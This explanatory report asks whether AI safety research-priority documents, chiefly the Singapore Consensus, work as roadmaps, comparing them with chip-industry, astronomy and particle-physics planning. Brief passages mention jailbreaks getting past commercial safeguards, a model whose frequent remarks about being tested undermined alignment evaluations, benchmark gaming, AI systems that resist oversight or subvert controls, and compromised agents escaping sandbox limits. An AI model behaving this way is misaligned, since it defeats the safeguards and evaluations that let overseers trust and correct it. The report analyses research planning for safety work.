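# Do AI safety research-priority documents work as roadmaps?

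## What the documents are, and five tests of a roadmap

AI safety research-priority documents set out which research problems deserve effort in order to make advanced AI systems safe. They usually have many authors, and researchers, institutes and governments have published them since 2015. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which has the widest group of contributors, came out of an international meeting in 2025 and appeared in a second edition in July 2026. Readers often call such documents roadmaps, but the word has a stricter meaning in industrial planning, where a roadmap sets measurable targets with dates, compares the routes to them, names who is responsible, and is revised as results come in. The difference matters to readers who want to know whether the research is on schedule.

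### The research and its vocabulary

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes technical AI safety research as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It leaves out research on AI policy. It focuses mainly on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do a wide range of tasks, so self-driving cars fall outside that focus.

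This report often uses five terms. The definitions below follow the glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026).

- Alignment is a system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.
- An evaluation is a systematic assessment, before or after release, of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or likely effects.
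- Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model's inner workings, including why it produced a particular output.
- Robustness is the property of behaving safely across a wide range of circumstances, deliberate attacks included.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

None of these comes with a unit of measurement. The definition of robustness, for example, doesn't specify how wide the range of circumstances has to be. Alignment is even harder to measure. Casper and colleagues note that the literature contains many definitions of it, not all compatible, and that in practice researchers study only whether a system behaves as intended, because they don't know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. Safety cases come from older safety-critical industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments*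 (2026) dates the surge of interest in them for advanced AI to 2024. It also argues that alignment researchers have moved far from the original practice, in which engineers use the safety case throughout a system's life to work out how to reduce harm. So anyone setting a target in this field must first choose what to measure, and colleagues may well object to the choice.

### Three families of document

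Consensus reports come out of international meetings. The 2026 Singapore Consensus drew its research proposals from earlier reports and frameworks. A draft went to a steering committee and everyone attending, then through several rounds of revision to bring out the points of broad agreement. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part. Casper and colleagues call the Singapore Consensus an "agenda-focused complement" to the *International AI Safety Report*, with which it is easily confused. The latter reviews the evidence on what AI can do and what harm it may cause, and makes no recommendations.

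Academics write most open-problem surveys, which review a research area and list its unanswered questions. Usman Anwar and colleagues wrote one in 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, about the kind of model that runs today's chatbots.

In a research agenda, a single institute or company states the work it intends to do, fund or encourage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, made safety cases, or arguments that a system is safe, one of its agendas in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recounts that AISI's researchers have since written sketches and templates of safety cases, including one for showing that a model can't do serious damage by hacking.

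Who writes a document affects what a reader can expect of it. An institute controls its own staff and budget, so it can assign a person and a sum of money to each task. A hundred people from rival companies and governments cannot easily commit one another's staff or money, and academics who survey a field have no authority to assign work to the researchers in it.

### How the word "roadmap" got attached

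The first Singapore report appeared in May 2025, and the trade press immediately called it a roadmap. The regulatory news service MLex used the word in both the headline and the summary of *Global AI experts chart roadmap for AI safety in Singapore-led consensus* (2025). Twelve days later, Werner (2025) called the report "a landmark international roadmap" in *Singapore Consensus Outlines Global Roadmap for AI Safety Research*, a news item for the AI audit firm BABL AI. Both pieces show how people in the business read the document, though neither is an authority on planning.

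The organisers used more modest language. The Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) web page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, lists "identifying and prioritising" valuable research areas as a key goal of the meeting. The report itself refers to identifying and synthesising priorities, and the 2026 edition keeps that wording and adds that it is "not a policy document".

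Only journalists promised a roadmap, so it would be unfair to fault the contributors for not delivering one. But the contributors did claim some of a roadmap's functions. They claimed to prioritise, which means putting some items ahead of others. SCAI calls the report "a living document", which implies that somebody will revise it. The organisers of the 2026 meeting wanted to drive investment in safety research so that it "keeps pace with capabilities advancement", and checking that requires some measure of both safety research and capabilities.

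### What planners mean by it

Garcia and Bray (1997) set out the method in detail in *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping*. They worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory which had to choose among technologies because its budget was shrinking. They complained that people were already using "roadmap" as "a synonym for a plan of any type", and for that reason they avoided using the word on its own. Their technology roadmap starts from a set of needs and identifies the critical requirements, the performance targets, and the alternative technologies and milestones for meeting those targets. Garcia also wrote a companion report, *Introduction to technology roadmapping*, on the chip industry's planning, the forerunner of that industry's later international roadmap (the ITRS). There she defines an industry-wide roadmap in similar terms, but adds that the whole industry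 shares the targets and the research path.

The procedure has thirteen steps in three phases. The first three steps make up the preliminary phase, in which sponsors check that people feel a need for the plan and that the right groups will take part, find leaders among those who will have to carry it out, and set its scope. An industry roadmap typically looks at least ten to fifteen years ahead, with intermediate points every three to five years.

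Seven steps then produce the document, which Garcia and Bray illustrate with an energy-efficient car. The participants first agree on the product. They then name its critical requirements, such as fuel economy, reliability, safety and cost, and set targets for them, such as 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005. Third, they pick the technology areas that could help, including materials, engine controls and sensors. Within each area, they turn the requirements into "technology drivers", the variables that determine which technologies are suitable, and set a target for each driver. For example, to reach 80 miles per gallon, the engine's computer may have to adjust its settings every so many milliseconds, which determines how fast the processor must run. Next, they list the technologies that could meet the drivers' targets, estimate when each will mature, and mark the points at which one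 would be selected or dropped. They then recommend which technologies to pursue, weighing cost against speed and performance, and may pursue several at once if uncertainty is high. Finally, they write the report, which also covers the current state of each area, the "show-stoppers" that would make the plan fail, and anything the plan leaves out.

Three steps remain after the draft. A much larger group criticises it, often at a workshop. The participants draw up an implementation plan of actual projects. Then they review and update both the roadmap and the plan, either on the company's normal planning cycle or, better, at the rate the technology is changing.

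This differs from a list of good ideas because its steps are linked. If the processor falls behind, everyone can see that the 2005 fuel target is in danger. A second guide, the International Energy Agency's *Energy Technology Roadmaps* (2014), says that in a well-designed roadmap, a reader can trace any project back to the goal it serves. By then, the agency had completed 20 global roadmaps for energy technologies.

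Garcia and Bray mention some looser kinds of roadmap. An emerging technology roadmap forecasts how a single technology will develop without tying it to a product. An issue-oriented roadmap, which the US Department of Energy used in cleaning up its sites, sounds much closer to an AI safety document because its purpose is to identify issues and their consequences. But even this looser definition requires a good deal, since the department's planners also tied each issue to project plans and budgets and used the results in a five-year plan.

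### The five tests

Five questions follow from the two guides. They apply to every kind of research-priority document, though some kinds will probably do better on them than others.

1. Targets: does the document attach a measure and a date to the results it calls for? Garcia and Bray define a target as the quantitative value that a technology driver must achieve by a certain date. The IEA gives the example of a 25% improvement in the energy efficiency of commercial buildings within ten years, with milestones along the way.
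2. Owners: has a named body accepted responsibility for each target or task? Garcia and Bray want the sponsorship to come from the group that will do the work. The IEA assigns tasks to particular groups, and observes that those who agreed to a task while the roadmap was being drafted often act on it more reliably.
3. Order: does the document rank its items by importance, or show which must come before which? These are different achievements. A field can agree on its most important problem and still not know what has to happen first.
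4. Resources: does it state the money, people or equipment that the work needs, and where they will come from? In Garcia and Bray's scheme much of this belongs in the separate implementation plan, so a document that points to such a plan passes.
5. Progress tracking: does anyone regularly publish a comparison of results with the earlier targets or priorities?

The last test goes beyond Garcia and Bray, who ask for routine review and revision. A company can do that privately, because everyone who needs the results works there. The IEA was writing for whole countries, with thousands of organisations involved, and ideally wants one body to gather results and serve as a central source of information about progress. AI safety research is similarly spread across companies, universities and governments, so an unpublished review would reach few of the people whose plans depend on it.

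A roadmap can still pass the tests when a target is missed. The IEA warns that even well-run efforts seldom follow a roadmap completely, most often because they run short of money or people, and it advises adjusting the plan and continuing. The tests concern whether an outsider could tell that a target had been missed, and who would then have to respond.

### One problem, written twice

Take the problem of "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. Here is an invented entry of the kind one finds in a list:

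> Develop methods that make language models more robust to jailbreaks.

And here is an invented roadmap entry for the same problem:

> By December 2028, cut the success rate of attacks on released models from 20% to 1%, on a test that Institute A will build by June 2027 and refresh every quarter. Companies B and C will each put $15 million into a rival defence. Institute A will publish the results twice a year, and the partners will drop the weaker defence in January 2028.

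The figures and the parties are fictitious, but the longer entry passes all five tests. It has a number and a date, and it gives jobs to three bodies. It has an order of dependence, because Institute A's test has to exist before anyone can compare the defences. It also has a budget and a schedule for publishing results. In June 2027 a reader could check whether Institute A had built its test.

The longer entry can also be wrong in many more ways. 1% may be far too lenient for a model that could help someone make a weapon. B and C may train their models to resist that particular test and little else; Casper and colleagues observe that developers regularly game AI benchmarks, the field's standardised tests. The short entry has no test to game and no deadline to miss. It will be as true in 2036 as it is now, which protects its authors from being proved wrong but gives little help to a funder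 who wants to know whether last year's money achieved anything.

A document that fails the tests may still be useful in other ways. Casper and colleagues hope that theirs will inform research funding, encourage rivals to share information, and support policy development. It is useful for scientists from competing companies and countries to agree on what the problems are, even before anyone has set a date. Garcia and Bray put consensus about needs first among the uses of roadmapping, and they also advise against starting a roadmap without good justification. A doctoral student looking for a topic may get more from a long, undated list of open questions than from a plan that has already chosen two defences and intends to drop one.

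## How the chip industry and astronomy plan research

For almost 25 years the chip industry planned its research with tables of dated numerical targets. US astronomers and particle physicists instead have a panel rank the large projects and attach costs to them. Both methods lasted because people with money used the results, but both have sometimes been badly wrong.

### From a Texas workshop to a world roadmap

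The industry's plan grew out of American worries about competition. Spencer and Seidel recount in *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004) that a government advisory committee brought together nearly 100 people in April 1991 to ask whether US firms could make a one-gigabit memory chip by 2000, roughly a generation ahead of forecasts. The participants produced a plan for doing it, but others in the industry wondered whether the speed-up was worth the money.

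The committee then asked the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the US trade body, to take over. Gordon Moore, then chairman of Intel, led the SIA's technology committee. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, is named after him. In November 1992, about 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas. They wrote down what each of the next five generations of chips, up to 2007, would need.

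They also treated the cost of production as a shared budget, which was new for the industry. The target cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon fell from $4.00 in 1992 to $3.50 in 2007. Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto the silicon, got 35% of that, metal layers and etching 25%, cleaning 20%, furnaces and implants 15%, and measurement 5%. If lithography went over its share, another area would have to spend less.

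Almost 300 people took part in the 1994 revision. Its organisers assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but nobody could agree on how to forecast a slowdown, so the assumption stayed, and this weakness recurred later.

Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the SIA in 1998, and the first full edition of the ITRS appeared the next year. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007) describes the routine that followed. Working groups on subjects such as lithography, packaging and measurement each wrote a chapter looking 15 years ahead. A committee with two to four members from each of the five regions coordinated the groups, which rewrote the whole document in odd-numbered years and corrected the tables in even-numbered ones.

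By 2005 the roadmap had 1,288 contributors, according to the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2005 Edition Executive Summary* (2005). Chipmakers supplied 53% of them and equipment and materials makers another 20%, so most of the people setting targets worked for companies that would have to meet them. Garcia and Bray recommend this kind of sponsorship. The roadmap was also cheap to produce. Spencer and Seidel estimate that the earlier US version cost about $1 million a year.

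### Reading one table

The figures below come from the 2007 edition. The original has a column for every year, and this version keeps every third one.

| Requirement | 2007 | 2010 | 2013 | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (DRAM) half-pitch, nm | 65 | 45 | 32 | 22 | 16 | 11 |
| Processor half-pitch, nm | 68 | 45 | 32 | 22 | 16 | 11 |
| Flash memory half-pitch, nm | 54 | 36 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 |
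| Processor gate length, nm | 25 | 18 | 13 | 9 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| On-chip clock, GHz | 4.7 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 9.2 | 11.5 | 14.3 |

Each row lists something an engineer can measure. The half-pitch is half the distance from one tightly packed wire to the next, so it indicates how finely a factory can print. The gate is the part of a transistor that switches the current on and off.

Each figure in the first row is about 0.7 times the one before it. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is roughly 0.5, a circuit shrunk by that ratio in both directions takes up half the area, and twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon. The row is Moore's law expressed in nanometres, with a doubling every three years.

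The years at the top mark when a technology reaches "production", meaning that one company has brought it into production and a second has followed, typically within three months. Laboratory demonstrations and press releases don't count, so anyone could check whether the industry had met the 2010 target.

The 2010 column lists the 45 nm wires, 18 nm gates and 5.9 GHz clock that all have to be ready that year. Other tables add requirements such as the number of wiring layers, the tolerable number of defects and the package's cost per pin. A chip needs all of these, and makers of etching machines can see from the column what processor designers will expect.

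The cells also have colours, which tell the reader how much to trust the number:

- White means that manufacturable solutions exist and engineers are optimising them.
- Yellow means that a solution is known and experts expect it to be ready in time, but it needs more development.
- A third marking means that only interim solutions are known, so production can start on time with workarounds.
- Red means that nobody knows a manufacturable solution.

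Engineers called the red region the "Red Brick Wall". The ITRS insisted that red numbers were warnings, not targets. Some would turn yellow and then white as research succeeded, perhaps late. The industry would never reach others, either because a workaround made them irrelevant or because progress had ended. Marking numbers red lets planners write down a figure for 2022 without pretending to know how to achieve it, and it shows research funders where a breakthrough would be worth most.

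The tables were also linked. According to the ITRS (2001), a working group could name one row of the overall table as the "driver" of a row in its own table. For instance, gate length might drive the required depth of certain layers in the transistor. If the industry then moved the gate-length target a year earlier, the depth target would also move a year earlier, unless the group decided otherwise. Most planning documents describe such dependencies only in words, or not at all.

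The ITRS specified what the chip industry needed and when, but left companies to work out how to meet those needs. Unlike the roadmaps that Garcia and Bray describe, it did not recommend which technologies to pursue. The 2001 edition lists some possible solutions only as illustrations, and endorses none of them so as not to discourage new ideas.

### Who used the dates, and who owned the targets

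The roadmap's main users were suppliers. Making a chip can take hundreds of stages, with machines and materials from many firms. Kenneth Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out in Fanatical Futurist's *The Death and Rebirth of Moore's Law* (2016) that a factory that needs 40 kinds of equipment and has only 39 can make nothing. In the same article, Paolo Gargini, who led the roadmapping for many years, describes its purpose modestly, saying that everyone would know roughly where they were going and could raise an alarm if they saw an obstacle.

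A shared date was valuable because suppliers had to deliver early versions of their tools and materials two to three years before first production. A firm selling equipment for the 45 nm memory of 2010 therefore needed an early version by 2007 or 2008, long before any customer placed a large order. Without a common date, it might finish two years early and run out of money, or finish two years late and miss the market.

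But the ITRS stated that taking part did not commit any company to the targets, and that nobody should use them as the basis for legal claims. On a strict reading, the ITRS therefore fails the test of ownership.

In practice, several bodies acted as owners of the roadmap. SEMATECH, a research consortium of US chipmakers and the government, adopted the early US roadmap as its strategic plan and organised its programmes around the roadmap's technologies. When the 1992 workshop concluded that the industry was neglecting design, testing and packaging, SEMATECH's board started work on them the next year. The US government used the roadmap to help set funding priorities. Companies also measured themselves against one another, and the ITRS accepted that this had made its targets, to some extent, a self-fulfilling prophecy. A chipmaker that fell a generation behind lost customers, which probably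 enforced the targets better than a signed commitment would have.

That mechanism failed when a few firms had to pay for something that benefited the whole industry. The best example is the plan to widen wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, from 300 mm to 450 mm. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area, so each pass through the factory produces more chips. The 2001 edition expected the industry to need the larger size by 2013. In 2005 the ITRS moved the date up to 2012, explaining that it had chosen the date less as a forecast than to make the working groups concentrate on the technical problems.

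Meeting that date required early tools by 2009. In 2007, no major supplier had announced a prototype, even for 2012. A factory for 450 mm wafers would probably have cost more than $4 billion, which few chipmakers could afford, so a supplier would be developing machines for a handful of customers who might never buy them. The 2007 edition widened the date to a range, 2012 to 2016. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition Executive Summary* (2013) gives 2018. The switch never happened, and leading chipmakers still use 300 mm wafers. Outsiders could see the date slip from one edition to the next, but the roadmap made no one responsible for paying for the switch.

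### How good the numbers were

All four editions give figures for 2013, so readers can compare the earlier expectations with what the ITRS recorded in 2013.

| Value for 2013 | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition | 2013 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (DRAM) half-pitch, nm | 32 | 32 | 32 | 28 |
| Processor half-pitch, nm | 32 | 32 | 32 | 40 |
| Processor gate length, nm | 13 | 13 | 13 | 20 |
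| On-chip clock, GHz | 19.3 | 23.0 | 7.3 | 5.5 |

The 2001 edition's forecast in the memory row was impressively accurate: twelve years later, the industry had beaten the target by 4 nm. It had beaten earlier targets as well. The 1994 roadmap set a target of 130 nm features for 2004, but memory makers had reached 90 nm by then, as the 2001 edition had forecast. In 1999 the ITRS had warned that a lack of known solutions might block progress at about 100 nm by 2005. In 2001 it moved that date up to 2003, because the industry was moving faster and would reach the problem sooner.

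Processors did less well. Their wires stayed at 40 nm from 2010 to 2013, and their gates were about 50% longer than planned.

The forecasts in the clock row held up worst. A processor's clock sets how fast it works through its instructions, and for decades a faster clock was the most visible sign of progress. The 2005 edition projected a rise from 5.2 GHz in 2005 to 73.1 GHz in 2020. Two years later, the projection for 2020 was 12.4 GHz.

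A note beneath the 2007 table gives the reason. The transistor group expected switching delay to shrink by about 14.7% a year, which would make transistors about 17% faster each year (1 ÷ 0.853 = 1.17). Earlier editions had assumed that clock speed would grow at the same rate. The chip design group now cut the clock's growth rate to about 8% a year, because clock speeds were already growing more slowly and because faster chips use more power. It wanted to keep each chip within 200 watts, which it believed was the most that manufacturers could affordably manage. The transistor group kept its 17% forecast. By 2013 the growth rate for the clock was down to 4%.

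People still disagree about what this shows about the roadmap. If the old figures were forecasts, they were terrible, but if they were targets, the industry sensibly gave up a goal that had become too expensive. The ITRS contains support for both readings. It described itself as "not so much a forecasting exercise" as a guide to where research should focus, and warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every number as certain to be implemented. In 2001 it described its top-level figures as a "top-down business incentive" to stop the working groups from becoming too conservative. But the foreword to the 2005 edition begins by saying that the roadmap will predict the main trends of the next 15 years, and a note on the tables describes them as current best estimates of timing.

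The defence is plausible for 2020 but much weaker for the near term. In 2005 the ITRS listed 9.3 GHz for 2007, and in 2007 it listed 4.7 GHz for that year. Suppliers needed two to three years' notice, so a figure for two years ahead had to be close to a forecast to be useful to them. In 1994 the organisers had assumed, for lack of an alternative, that old trends would continue, and that assumption seems to have stayed in this row for a few years after the evidence turned against it.

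Even so, it is a strength of the method that someone who had never worked in the industry could find the error in ten minutes. The ITRS published the old number, then the new number in the same row of the same table, with a reason for the change and the name of the group that made it.

### Why the industry stopped

The roadmap depended on a common measure of progress, which failed before the funding did. Until 2005 the ITRS used the "technology node", in effect the half-pitch of memory chips, as a single number for the state of the whole industry. The 2005 edition dropped it because processors and flash memory were by then shrinking on their own schedules. By the 2013 edition, the market had also changed. Phones and tablets had overtaken microprocessors in volume, and designers who had once cared only about performance now mainly tried to save power.

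Gargini attributes the end of the old format to a change in who made the decisions. Foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, and "fabless" firms, which design chips but own no factories, let phone and computer makers specify what they wanted. The industry then began to work from the product's requirements instead of starting with the transistor. The 2015 edition, relabelled ITRS 2.0, was an attempt to adapt to this change by starting with whole systems. According to MIT Technology Review, it also suggested that making transistors smaller would stop being economical after 2021.

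There was no next edition of the ITRS. The SIA told participants that it would not fund further work on it, according to Semiconductor Digest's *New roadmap, new strategy*. The SIA's official explanation, quoted by HPCwire, refers only vaguely to "ever-evolving research needs and technology challenges".

Several documents have taken over parts of the job. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, started the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) under Gargini. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan describes the IRDS approach as driven by applications, and IEEE lists editions from 2016 to a 2025 update. The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), an industry-backed research consortium, published a roadmap for microelectronics and advanced packaging, known as MAPT, in 2023. The SIA, which had once divided the cost of a square centimetre of silicon into percentages, issued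 a plain list of research priorities in October 2025, much like the documents AI safety researchers publish.

### Ranking instead of measuring

Spencer and Seidel hoped that other sciences would copy the chip roadmap, but they acknowledged that a roadmap is out of date as soon as it is written. They also acknowledged that basic researchers believe their work is too unpredictable to plan, and that universities think individual investigators should choose their own subjects. Astronomers avoid much of this by planning which telescopes to build without trying to plan the discoveries.

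About every ten years since the 1960s, a committee of the US National Academies has surveyed astronomy and ranked large projects for the government to fund. NASA, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy commissioned the latest of these decadal surveys, *Pathways to Discovery in Astronomy and Astrophysics for the 2020s* (2021). The survey's top-ranked space project was a telescope about six metres across that could look for signs of life on planets around other stars. The committee estimated the cost at $11 billion and expected a launch in the first half of the 2040s. It also said NASA should spend several years developing the technology and pass a review before committing to the full mission.

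Independent cost estimates became part of the process because scientists are bad at estimating what their own projects will cost. The survey published in 2001 put its first choice, now the James Webb Space Telescope, at about $1 billion. It cost roughly $10 billion and launched in December 2021. For the 2010 survey, the Academies hired an outside contractor to estimate costs and technical risks, which helped, but not enough. The contractor's estimate for the top choice, now the Roman Space Telescope, was $1.6 billion. In 2016 the mid-decade review, which US law requires, found that the cost was growing and recommended that NASA get an independent assessment before going further. The assessors judged the design too expensive, and NASA cut it back to about $3.2 billion. That was still twice the original estimate, but the review had led NASA to change the design while there was still time.

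Particle physicists go further and plan for not getting the money. The Particle Physics Project Prioritization Panel, or P5, advises the Department of Energy and the NSF, which tell it what budgets to assume. In 2014 it drew up programmes for three budgets, two constrained and one with no fixed limit. It left DESI, an instrument for mapping millions of galaxies, out of the programme for the lower constrained budget but kept it in the programme for the higher one. DESI was funded and began its survey in 2021. The panel's 2023 report also planned for two budgets. One follows the spending levels in a 2022 law and then grows by 3% a year, while the other grows by 2% a year throughout. The report ranks the major new projects from first to fifth.

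This is a harder test of consensus than writing a list, because a physicist who has spent ten years preparing an experiment may learn that it will go ahead only if Congress provides generous funding.

| Test | ITRS | Decadal survey | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Yes, with a number for each year | Partly: named projects with approximate dates | Partly: named projects with approximate dates |
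| Owners | Not on paper, but often in practice | Mostly: each project has an intended agency | Mostly: two agencies commission the report |
| Order | Yes, by dependence | Yes, by rank and partly by dependence | Yes, by rank within each budget |
| Resources | No budget for the research | Yes, with independent cost estimates | Yes, under more than one budget |
| Progress tracking | Yes, every year | Yes, halfway through the decade | Partly, mostly through the next panel |

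The chip industry could pass the first test because, for about 30 years, shrinking a chip's features improved nearly everything about it, including its cost, speed and power use. Rivals could therefore quantify progress without first having to agree on what it meant. When smaller features stopped bringing these gains, first in clock speed and then more widely, the tables grew more complicated and the sponsors lost interest.

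Astronomers have no common unit for comparing research on planets with research on black holes, so they settle on a ranking by argument. The ranking is worth the effort because a few agencies fund nearly all the large projects and have asked for the advice, though they are free to ignore it. The 2021 survey's first choice among ground-based projects was a US share in two giant telescopes, one in Chile and one planned for Hawaii, but in 2025 the NSF advanced only the one in Chile to its final design phase. P5's first choice among new projects in 2023 was CMB-S4, a set of telescopes for studying the oldest light in the universe, which the astronomers had also endorsed. In 2024 the NSF declined to move it forward because the South Pole station where some of the telescopes would stand needed repairs first.

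## The Singapore Consensus read against the tests

Neither edition of the Singapore Consensus has dated targets, a budget or a named body responsible for any of its research, which is unsurprising given who wrote them. The results on order and progress tracking are more mixed, with the 2026 edition doing somewhat better than the first.

### How the contributors wrote it

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), a planning committee of eight academics, drafted the first edition of *Singapore Consensus* starting from the *International AI Safety Report* and 13 other documents, including surveys of open problems and agendas from single organisations. They sent the draft to everyone attending a one-day meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, which drew more than 100 people from 11 countries. The report appeared in May, after several rounds of written and in-person comments.

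The second edition followed the same method with a larger steering committee. All eight members stayed and six joined, including people from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the Singapore government agency that hosts the meetings. Bengio, Kankanhalli and the rest of the committee (2026) worked with the lead writers Casper, Mindermann and Galeev. The meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026.

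Neither account of the process includes a vote, a scoring exercise or any other step in which participants ranked the topics. This limits what "consensus" can mean, because rounds of comment can show that nobody strongly objects to an item but not whether participants would fund it ahead of the next one. Participants can also ask for a new item without giving up another. The physicists on P5, by contrast, work within an assumed budget, so each project they add pushes another one out.

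Participants also spoke only for themselves. The contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei, but they are listed with a note that their views "do not necessarily reflect those of their affiliated organisations". The first edition has the same note. The note probably made it easier for rivals to take part, and it means that a company's presence on the list does not commit the company to anything.

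### What the organisers wanted from it

IMDA officials, as well as journalists, called the 2025 Consensus a roadmap. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI website, the officials wrote that it was "not merely a list of ideas" and that it gave governments and developers "a globally aligned research roadmap".

They seem to have meant "roadmap" more loosely than a planner would. They expected it to help countries build local systems in line with international best practice. They also hoped the Consensus would give countries a common language, particularly in Southeast Asia, and encourage universities to take up safety research. None of these aims needs a schedule, and a government without a large research programme of its own could reasonably want them all.

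The officials also promised to update the text as technology changed and as governments, industry and civil society sent in feedback. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's page about the 2025 meeting, *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)*, likewise invites views from researchers. Neither the officials nor the institute mentioned results as a reason to revise the text. The chip industry's planners, by contrast, rewrote their tables when a technology arrived early or late.

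By 2026 the organisers wanted the scientists to identify priorities and, as a new goal, to "surface areas that require more investment". This brings the exercise closer to the advice that astronomers give NASA.

### Three parts, then four

Both editions sort the research by the stage at which a safeguard acts. Safety engineers call this approach defence in depth. They use several layers of protection so that if one fails, another may still prevent the harm.

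The 2025 edition has three layers. Risk assessment covers research on how likely and how severe a harm is. One method is the "uplift study", in which researchers compare how well people do a task, such as planning a cyberattack, with and without an AI system's help. Development covers specifying how an AI system should behave, designing it to behave that way, and verifying that it does. Control covers how operators monitor the system after release and step in if necessary.

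The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, for harms that the other three don't prevent. Its topics include faster repair of software flaws, screening of commercial orders for synthetic DNA, and shared reporting of AI incidents.

In most entries in each part, the writers define a problem, cite recent work on it, and finish with what remains to be done. For instance, an entry on tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data ends with "improving the efficiency and scalability of these methods" as a research frontier. It includes no figure for how efficient the methods are today or how efficient they have to become.

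### Deadlines for the dangers, none for the research

The 2025 edition contains hardly any numbers. The 2026 edition has plenty:

- Revenue from the most advanced models grew by over 400% in a year.
- A public competition turned up more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.
- Photorealistic AI videos that appear to show child sexual abuse rose by over 26,000% between 2024 and 2025.
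- Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, trail the best closed models by an estimated 3 to 12 months.

All of these describe AI, or the harm it does, as of mid-2026. None is a level that the research should reach.

Bengio and colleagues do give some time horizons. They write that improving tests for dangerous capabilities "may be critical on the timescale of several months". They expect hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to spread to other models and cause disruption within months. They also think a major AI-assisted biological attack may become possible "within months or years".

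These horizons are estimates of when trouble may arrive. A planner would work backwards from such an estimate, as chip suppliers did with their early tools. If dangerous hacking abilities will be widespread by early 2027, the planner would work out which tests have to exist by the end of 2026 and what they must be able to detect. The 2026 edition has no such calculation. It also gives no measure of what would make a test better, so a reader in December 2026, five months after publication, could not use it to judge whether the critical work was on schedule.

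Part of the trouble is that the field lacks the necessary measures. Both editions call for risk thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a developer must act, and the 2026 edition also calls for "clear, operationalizable red lines" for the loss of human control. It proposes ways to measure how far AI has taken over AI research, such as the capital share of research spending, the division of effort between human researchers and AI, the number of incidents in which AI systems subvert controls, and whether automated safety research keeps up with automated work on capabilities. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that "even basic metrics" of this kind still need to be developed.

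The organisers adopted the goal of keeping safety research in step with capabilities before anyone had a way to measure progress towards it. Fields often do this, and it isn't necessarily a mistake, but a roadmap would have made developing that measure the first task, with a deadline and someone responsible for it.

### Who should do the work

The main report usually assigns responsibility to "companies", "governments", "researchers" or nobody. Many entries contain some version of the phrase "frontiers for future work include", which doesn't name anyone to do the work. The most urgent appeal to governments is that preparing for AI-enabled terrorism "may be particularly crucial in the coming months", but it doesn't specify which governments should prepare or which departments should lead.

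The Singapore Consensus often names organisations, but as sources of evidence. Anthropic reported that attackers misused its model in a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of one Anthropic model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Neither organisation accepts a task in the text.

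The companion report, which the organisers published with the 2026 edition, comes closer to assigning jobs. It deals with AI agents, systems that plan and act over many steps with little supervision, and it sets out ten principles for managing their risks. It then divides the practical work by role. Take interruptibility, the principle that people must be able to stop an agent:

- The developer builds the stop mechanism outside the agent's own reasoning, so that the agent can't tamper with it.
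- The deployer, meaning the business that puts the agent to use, decides how serious an anomaly must be before someone intervenes.
- Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs must be able to reverse what it has done. This could be the deployer, the cloud provider or both.

If an agent permanently damages a customer's files, this gives the customer somewhere to start, although the deployer and the cloud provider may still blame each other.

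The companion report also has a sensible way of telling good practice from good intentions: it looks for measures that several organisations have adopted independently, and treats these as signs of convergence. One example is the principle of least privilege, giving an agent no more access than its current task requires. The report found that OpenAI runs its coding agent with network access off by default. Anthropic isolates both the file system and the network, because a compromised agent could use either one to escape the limits on the other. Regulators and standards bodies in Singapore, China and the United States recommend versions of the same principle.

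All this concerns running today's agents safely. The companion report ends with seven gaps for future work, including how to govern groups of agents, how to assess agents that keep changing themselves, and how to price insurance against their failures. It assigns roles for the practical work but not for any of these gaps, and it describes even the practical findings as "exploratory".

### Priorities without a ranking

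The conclusion of the 2026 edition welcomes a "high level of agreement among the contributors on priorities", but notes a few lines later that not all contributors agree on "how to best *prioritize* the research objectives outlined here".

Both can be true if "priorities" means a set of worthwhile topics. The contributors agree on which topics belong in the set but disagree about which should come first. A process built on comments could hardly have produced an agreed ranking.

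The 2026 edition narrows its priorities somewhat. Its executive summary names three as critical: preventing and withstanding misuse, making open-weight models safer, and finding tests and controls that work on AI systems that resist oversight. Contributors chose these because of the past year's events, such as the rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, and that is a proper reason to change a plan. But the categories are very wide. For the first one alone, the summary refers readers to three of the report's four parts.

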